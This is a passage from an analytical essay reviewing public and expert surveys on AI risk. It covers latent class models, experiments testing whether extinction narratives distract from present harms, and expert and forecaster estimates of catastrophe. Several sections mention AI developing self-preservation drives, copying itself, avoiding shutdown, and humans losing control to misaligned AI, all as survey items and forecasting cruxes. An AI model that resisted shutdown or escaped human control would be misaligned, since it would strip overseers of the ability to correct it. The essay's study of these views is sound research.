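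The model's assumption that answers are unrelated within a class also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. People in the same class who worried more about one danger still tended to worry more about others, as would be expected if each class covered a range on a scale of worry. Rafe and colleagues attribute the failures to the questions' shared answer formats, which may well be part of the explanation.

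Two results support the model. It assigned people to classes with an average accuracy of 89%, and it reached the same solution from every set of starting values. But that kind of stability can be misleading. In a simulation by Pinto and colleagues, an algorithm split a population that varied smoothly, and it made the split in the same place on every run.

Distrust of AI rises with concern across three of the classes, but opinions about AI driving do not follow the same pattern. When the survey asked whether AI or humans drive better, the Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers most, although two other classes were more worried about AI. On a four-point scale where higher numbers favour human drivers, they averaged 2.64, compared with 2.42 for Extreme Alarm and 2.32 for the AI Ambivalent. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the Moderate Skeptics having the second-highest distrust of AI.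 Their own figures contradict this, since 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrust AI, against 68% and 79% in the two more worried classes, so the driving result remains unexplained.

Trust may still be partly separate from worry. On an index of association from 0 to 1, the six worries scored 0.33 to 0.45 with one another but only 0.13 to 0.18 with trust. Many people in each class must therefore differ from its typical view on trust, so trust may be a second dimension that cuts across the classes rather than a trait that sets one group apart.

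The survey also asked about dangers unrelated to AI, which helps with the problem of people who always pick high numbers. Members of the Extreme Alarm class rated speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and three other road hazards as worse problems than the two least worried classes did. Rafe and colleagues see this as a sign of underlying cultural worldviews, but general anxiety or a tendency to give strong answers would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, some apparent worry about AI is evidently not specific to AI.

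As in Clearer Thinking's survey, demographic traits poorly predicted which class a person belonged to. Ten traits, including party and ideology, gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no predictive value. When Rafe and colleagues analyzed Republicans and Democrats separately, the four classes had nearly the same profiles in both parties, with a similarity index of 0.96 out of 1.

### Surveys that also ask about benefits

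Survey questions that cover only worries can reveal little besides how worried people are. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans about benefits as well as risks, and identified five segments. The data are from 2020, and the percentages below are as quoted by Rafe and colleagues.

| Segment | Perceived risks and benefits | Percent |
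|---|---|---|
| Negative | Risks outweigh benefits | 33.3 |
| Ambivalent | Both high | 28.5 |
| Tepid | Slightly more benefits than risks | 24.0 |
| Ambiguous | Both moderate | 7.5 |
| Indifferent | Both low | 6.6 |

These segments cannot be ordered on a single scale. Ambivalent and indifferent people both see risks and benefits as balanced, but only ambivalent people expect AI to matter a great deal. None of the five segments is enthusiastic, seeing large benefits and small risks. The split between doomers and accelerationists therefore did not appear among the American public in 2020, where any accelerationist group was too small for this method to detect.

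Sweden comes closer to having two camps. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of Swedish adults to take part in 2024, and 1,026 of them, about a quarter, completed the survey. It asked whether AI will or will not lead to each of several outcomes. A latent class analysis of five of these questions produced three groups:

- Optimists, 47% of respondents, nearly all expected medical breakthroughs (96%), and most expected better living standards (60%). Few expected mass unemployment (21%), serious damage to democracy (14%) or superintelligent machines beyond human control (11%).
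- Ambivalents, 42%, mostly expected medical breakthroughs too (81%), but also mass unemployment (70%), damage to democracy (69%) and uncontrollable superintelligence (65%).
- Skeptics, 11%, expected little of either kind. A third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected better living standards.

Fors Connolly and colleagues call this a "polarized perspective". I think "polarized" is too strong, even though nearly nine in ten respondents were in two groups that disagree about every danger. Each question allowed only "will" or "will not", so a Swede who thought mass unemployment a 45% chance and one who thought it impossible gave the same answer. A class model can then find two groups in a single-peaked population, as in the earlier example with three yes-or-no questions. The three-class model had the best BIC, while a four-class model did best on another criterion with a lighter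 penalty for complexity. The Swedish data are compatible with either two camps or a broad middle that the questions could not record.

The Swedish results show that "dismissive" can describe both optimists, who dismiss the dangers but expect AI to transform medicine, and skeptics, who doubt that AI will change much. An argument that AI is more powerful than people realize might worry the skeptics, but optimists might simply welcome it.

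The groups also vary a good deal between surveys. Rafe and colleagues found that American men were about twice as likely as women to belong to the least concerned class rather than the largest one. In Sweden, men had higher odds than women of being ambivalent rather than optimistic. This is only weak evidence against natural groups, since the surveys differ in country, year and questions, but if the groups were natural, we would expect more agreement.

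Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analyzed answers from 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries, collected between 2017 and 2023, on whether AI and robots would take jobs. Of these, 7% strongly disagreed, 30% disagreed, 46% agreed and 18% strongly agreed. The answers form a single peak on a scale with no midpoint. In Brazil, however, large shares chose each extreme in every wave. The wording changed between waves, so the totals are rough, but Brazil stands out even from countries that got the same questions in the same years.

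### Extinction against present harms

Most of the questions in these surveys concern jobs, privacy, bias and false information, so they are good evidence about worry over AI in general but weak evidence about worry over catastrophic risk. Only Clearer Thinking and the Swedish researchers asked about something close to catastrophic risk, with one question each on superintelligence. Those two questions are still enough for a first test of whether one camp fears extinction and another fears the harms AI does today.

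In Clearer Thinking's survey, people who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about each of the 15 other items, the opposite of what two separate camps would produce. Every correlation was statistically significant at the 0.002 level, so with 403 participants even the weakest was at least about 0.15. Participants read a definition describing an AI that far surpasses humans and might shape civilization in harmful ways. Half of them also read a longer text warning that such a system could end all life on Earth.

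In Sweden, the same people tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence, mass unemployment and damage to democracy. If answers within each class are unrelated, as the model assumes, the class figures imply that about 60% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence also expected mass unemployment, compared with about 30% of the rest. The figures for damage to democracy are almost identical.

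People still worry about some dangers more than others. In Clearer Thinking's survey of 16 worries, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence ranked 13th, although its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned". The public seems to worry about both kinds of danger, and more about the near ones, rather than splitting into two camps that each care about one.

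Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report that questions about existential risks (catastrophic threats to humanity) and immediate risks load on different factors, whereas Clearer Thinking found one dominant factor. These findings may be compatible, because distinct factors can still be correlated, as mathematical and reading ability are.

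Suppose a survey has eight questions about catastrophe and eight about present harms. Questions of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and questions of different kinds at 0.4. The average correlation is then 0.49, and the first factor accounts for (1 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4)/16, or 52.5% of the variance, almost exactly as in Clearer Thinking's results. A smaller factor, with 12.5%, separates the two kinds of worry. The people in this example distinguish catastrophe from present harm, but those who worry more about one also tend to worry more about the other. A separate factor for catastrophe would have been hard to find in Clearer Thinking's survey anyway, because so few of its 16 questions concerned catastrophe.

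In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose agents, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% had no opinion. Both options concern harm to humanity, and a person could cause a catastrophe by using AI to design a pandemic virus, without any system escaping control. The 52% therefore should not be counted as people who care about present harms rather than extinction.

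The same poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. At least 26% of all respondents had this concern but chose humans as the greater worry, even if everyone who chose agents, volunteered "no harm" or had no opinion was also concerned.

### The distraction argument

Much of the hostility between researchers who study extinction risk and those who study present harms comes from the claim that the two topics compete for limited attention. According to this argument, gripping stories about the end of humanity distract the public, the press and legislators from biased algorithms, fake pornography and lost jobs, which are doing damage now. Many critics add that this suits AI companies, because talk of a speculative future danger burdens them less than rules about the products they already sell.

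The argument became prominent in 2023, after the open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today, and called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a Guardian report from October 2023 in which an expert called doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger AI already poses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee considered catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

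The argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. But someone who becomes alarmed about superintelligence may start to read about AI in general and become more concerned about bias too. Attention to extinction could also displace subjects unrelated to AI. Hoes and Gilardi have tested which of these happens among individual readers.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from an online pool: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The main groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on existential risks, another on immediate risks and a third on AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is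 of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be, though not every study included all three ratings.

The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the number of tests.

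| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
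| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven differences for immediate risks are positive, though they should be negative if the headlines also distracted people from present harms. In the first study, the headlines about existential risk raised the perceived danger of immediate harms nearly two-thirds as much as that of existential ones. People seem to have become more worried about both kinds of risk instead of shifting their worry from one to the other, which fits the strong general factor in Clearer Thinking's results.

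The exception is the second study, in which people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the distraction effect that critics predict, and it deserves some weight because it only narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and did not reproduce it. The published figures imply that the effect in that study was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a slight distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. The mean of the two estimates is about −0.15 points, which is a very small change.

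Participants in all groups worried more about the immediate harms. They rated existential risks as less likely and AI as less capable of causing them. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which probably widened that gap. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, more than twice as many people thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years as within ten. Participants also gave existential and immediate risks about the same impact rating, although the end of humanity would surely matter more than a biased hiring program. They may have rated both near the top of the scale or understood "significant" loosely, so I would not rely heavily on the impact ratings, including the one that supports the critics.

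In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not have to make people less watchful about current ones. That seems right for individual readers in the short run. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and they moved opinion about existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A longer campaign could have effects that do not appear after a single sitting.

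The ratings also don't capture the limits on attention that the distraction argument depends on. A participant can rate every danger a 9, but editors, legislators and foundations have limited space, time and money, so they have to choose among them. Their attention could shift away from bias even if no reader became less concerned about it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

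There is little sign that governments dropped AI's present harms to focus on extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the debate, dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. But nobody knows what the order would have contained without the warnings about extinction. Researchers could test this better by tracking news coverage, bills and grants over several years to see whether attention to present harms fell when extinction was in the news. They could also run an experiment in which legislators or journalists divide a fixed budget of time or money among AI's dangers.

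## Whether AI researchers and forecasters form two camps

Few voters count AI among their main concerns, so most have little reason to take a firm side on catastrophic risk. AI researchers have had more reason to do so, and the main evidence that they fall into two camps is Field's survey.

### Two viewpoints among 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. The AI safety researchers came mainly from a Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

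Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field wrote the statements by rewording the nine most common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives seven of the statements, with the mean rating in each profession and the standard deviation (SD) for the whole sample.

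| Statement | Agree (%) | Mean | SD | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 | 2.98 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37 | 3.06 | 1.07 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43 | 3.13 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
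| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.39 | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17 | 2.17 | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 3.92 | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professional groups are tiny. Every mean for safety researchers matches a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7, for example) and every mean for industry matches a whole number of fourteenths, so these groups probably have seven and 14 members. Half-point gaps between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

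Field then drew a network of beliefs, linking any two whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. People who thought AIs would be mere tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" viewpoint. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" viewpoint expect AIs to develop drives of their own and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Those with the "tool" beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints".

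### From correlated beliefs to groups of people

The network in this analysis links beliefs and does not sort people into groups. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. If both answers followed a bell curve, someone above average on one would be above average on the other 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some links in the network were stronger, but even those would not imply two groups. The statements also all started as objections to AI safety, so a general attitude for or against the field would be enough to make the answers correlate.

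Many respondents must have held beliefs from both viewpoints. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both, or nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. The two beliefs are compatible, because someone can think that a danger gets too much attention and still want researchers to take care.

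The standard deviations, which run from 1.03 to 1.32 across the nine statements, exclude two camps at the extremes but not milder camps at 2 and 4. It is possible to go a little further, because Field gives the percentage who agreed with each statement as well as the mean and the standard deviation. There are five unknown percentages, one for each answer. They have to add up to 100 and match the three published figures, which leaves only one of them free to vary, and none can be negative. The share who gave the middle answer must then lie within these limits:

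| Statement | Share who answered 3 |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 22–38% |
| Future AIs will be tools | 20–46% |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 9–38% |
| We can always turn AIs off | 0–33% |

At least a fifth of respondents were therefore undecided about whether AIs will have drives or be mere tools, the question the two viewpoints are named after. The published figures for the off-switch question are consistent with either many respondents in the middle or none. Field could settle this by publishing the percentage for each answer.

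The differences between professions do not closely match the viewpoints either. Safety researchers differ most from the others, by 1.4 to 2 points, on whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch will work. But they barely differ on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which is supposed to be a central belief of the "agent" viewpoint. Some respondents fit neither description. One said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI, when slow damage such as fake news, rising inequality and automated weapons could build up instead.

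### Whether sceptics just haven't heard the arguments

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence, the argument that AIs with very different goals would still tend to seek self-preservation, were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

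More experts are familiar with instrumental convergence than Field's abstract suggests. The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but in the results this is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another figure shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little. People can also accept the argument without knowing its name. Since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, at least 14% expected this despite knowing next to nothing about the term.

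Knowledge and concern are also only weakly linked. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. The 15% figure for scalable oversight represents roughly four people.

Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment than people who find the idea silly. The sample also includes safety researchers recruited through a fellowship, who are bound to know the vocabulary and chose their careers because they were concerned. In a sample this small, a few such people could produce much of the correlation. Repeating the analysis without them would be an easy way to check.

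Field's survey also included an experiment, which avoids both problems. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, an article from *WIRED* that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, served as the baseline. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

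Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews that resist new arguments, but the evidence for that is weak. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each text. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to detect a shift of about a quarter of a point, and a shift that small would probably have gone undetected here. The result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the arguments, though a five-minute excerpt is a limited explanation.

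### How likely researchers think extinction is

A much larger survey asked AI researchers for probabilities. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts asked each participant one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

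| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

The standard deviations look enormous beside a median of 5%, and they show that researchers disagree a lot. They do not show whether there are two peaks. For that, it helps to know how many answers fall in each part of the scale. Grace and colleagues give the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles for the first question, 19 points, which places the 75th percentile at about 20%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the same answers and found that the middle 90% run from 0% to 70%. Together these figures give a rough outline of the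 distribution:

| Estimate | Share of researchers | Share per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | about 50% | 10% |
| 5–20% | about 25% | 1.7% |
| 20–70% | about 20% | 0.4% |
| 70–100% | about 5% | 0.2% |

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk are most common near zero and become steadily rarer at higher values. No second large group appears near the top, and about nine times as many researchers gave estimates between 5% and 70% as gave higher ones. Ranges this wide could hide a small cluster, for instance at 50%. They also don't distinguish researchers who think extinction is practically impossible from those who put it at 3%, though the two groups may disagree strongly about what to do.

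Many researchers are also both hopeful and worried. Another question asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

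Researchers also did not split into those who want to stop and those who want to race. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. They clearly disagreed, but four in five chose one of the three middle answers, and there was no dip at the current speed to suggest two camps. Seventy percent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, so many who wanted faster progress must also have wanted more safety research.

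AI Impacts had asked two of the extinction questions in 2022, before ChatGPT made the subject famous. The standard deviations of the answers barely changed, from 22.1 and 26.2 points in 2022 to 23.0 and 26.0 in 2023. There is thus no sign that the debate of 2023 drove researchers much further apart, though with only about 150 respondents per question in 2022, the surveys could have missed a modest change. All of this evidence describes opinion three years ago, and researchers may well think differently now.

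### The dispute over the survey

Several researchers objected to the survey as soon as the results came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey raised the possibility of extinction without specifying how it would happen. Some critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

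Dietterich's objection about the assumption applies to the question about good and bad outcomes, which asked researchers to assume that such machines would exist, but not to the three questions about extinction. Those didn't include the assumption, and researchers gave slightly higher answers to them.

The evidence is better for the wider complaint that the way a question is asked affects the estimates. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%. In another study, described by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of how unlikely various rare events are. AI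 researchers' answers probably vary less than that. Still, the difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey means very little, and the shape of the distribution near zero could easily change with the wording.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided probabilities. They surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, including answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk was named by 3.4%, malicious use by 10.6%, misuse by 9.9% and misinformation by 8.8%. Adding everyone who mentioned alignment and control, advanced AI or human disempowerment raises the first figure to about 10% at most.

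O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a correction to the emphasis on speculative, long-term dangers. It corrects the impression that researchers think about little else, but it does not contradict the earlier survey. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably name misinformation as the main worry, since misinformation is already here. The answers were also scattered over about 50 topics, with none above 11%, so the 3.4% is not unusual for this question, even though it looks small beside almost any majority. The open answers fit a field with many concerns better than a field with two camps.

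The other dispute is about who answered the survey. Eighty-five percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and those who worry about extinction may have been more willing to respond. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

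AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey on four grounds. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could be committed AI safety researchers. The median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought.

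These are good reasons to trust the median, but weaker reasons to trust the share of researchers with high estimates. If researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, and made up 40% of respondents, they would make up only 25% of the field. But this kind of bias would not support the two-camp claim. If worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey, the real distribution has a thinner tail and more researchers near zero, which would make the field closer to a consensus with dissenters. The survey could hide a second peak only if it missed mainly the most worried researchers, and none of the critics suggests that.

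O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is at least as open to this objection. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses analyzed came from about 4% of the people invited.

### More than two positions

Unlike these two surveys, a 2025 study described by O'Donovan and colleagues sorted researchers into groups. Luye Bao and two colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about AI's risks and benefits. They analysed the answers with latent profile analysis, a relative of latent class analysis for answers on a numerical scale, and settled on five profiles. The largest, with 41% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", which meant seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were "ambiguous", 21% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. The profiles may not be natural groups, but ambivalence should not have been the most common profile if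 AI scientists were divided into enthusiasts and alarmists.

People who speak publicly about AI also hold more than two positions. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts' published statements into three groups:

- The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose its power for good.
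- The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over much human work without transforming the world order or causing extinction.

People in the first two groups broadly agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. So an expert who takes superintelligence seriously may want either to win the race or to stop it. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Their method can't show how common each view is, because they chose the categories themselves and covered only people who make public statements.

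The worried side is also divided. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts, all of whom took existential risk seriously to some degree. Seven accepted, at least in part, the usual story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more worried about instability, extreme inequality or a slow collapse of human institutions. There was also no consensus on their own movement's mistakes. Some criticized it for supporting the leading AI companies and some for pushing an unhelpful pause. McLean looked for a diverse group, which probably exaggerates the disagreement, but a survey that only counted people for and against would not show these differences.

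### A debate between people chosen to disagree

In a forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and compare forecasts, found a wide gap between specialists in various dangers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project, in April and May 2023, in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why they disagreed.

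The "concerned" group consisted of 11 specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The "sceptical" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

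The concerned and sceptical groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. From start to end, the median fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

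Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The institute therefore asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. For example, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and pick an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%, which averages to the original figure (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Even with shifts this large, the event is worth only 5–10% as much, by the institute's measure, as an oracle's answer to whether the catastrophe will happen.

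One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities mattered little to either group.

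The disagreement shrank when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical argument.

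Several sceptics gave low forecasts but didn't find them reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The project is good evidence that intelligent people can argue about AI risk for weeks without converging. But the institute chose participants for their opposed views, so their disagreement is not evidence that experts in general are split. Picking the 11 tallest and 11 shortest of a thousand adults would likewise produce two widely separated groups, even if most of the thousand were of middling height. The two groups also differed in profession. Most of the sceptics were skilled general forecasters, so the gap is mainly between forecasters and AI specialists who were already worried.

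The AI Impacts survey suggests how many researchers the project left out. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles were 19.9 percentage points apart. People usually answer in round numbers, so those percentiles were probably 0.1% and 20%, almost exactly the final medians of the project's sceptical and concerned groups. If so, about half of the AI researchers in the survey gave estimates between the two groups' medians.

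Superforecasters and specialists in the earlier tournament were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions covered several kinds of danger, and accuracy about the next three years may not carry over to 2100.

### Newer forecasts and the public

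The institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty would be much smaller if the experts belonged to two entrenched camps.

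*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's most recent forecasts of catastrophe, made in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Speed can't explain all of it, because this fivefold difference is much smaller than the one in 2023 between the sceptics and the concerned group, whose final medians differed by a factor of more than 160.

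The institute published only medians for these questions, which can't show whether the experts' answers had one peak or two. Its panel does provide some evidence about change over time. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, so they converged rather than polarized, at least on how important AI will be.

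Experts differ more clearly from the public than from superforecasters. In the spring of 2026, 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, an earlier Pew Research Center comparison of the public with 1,013 AI experts also found the experts more optimistic. Despite their optimism, Pew's experts shared the public's wish for more regulation.

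The panel's experts and superforecasters were more hopeful about AI overall than the public, but they also thought it much more likely to cause a disaster. In the May and June forecasts, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

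## Dread and the unknown: how AI compares with other hazards

Since the 1970s, psychologists who study other technologies have found that people's worry about a hazard depends on much more than how many deaths they expect from it. This may help explain why the public is gloomier about AI than experts who expect more disasters. The psychologists' methods can be used to compare AI with nuclear power, cars and other dangers.

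### Mapping hazards

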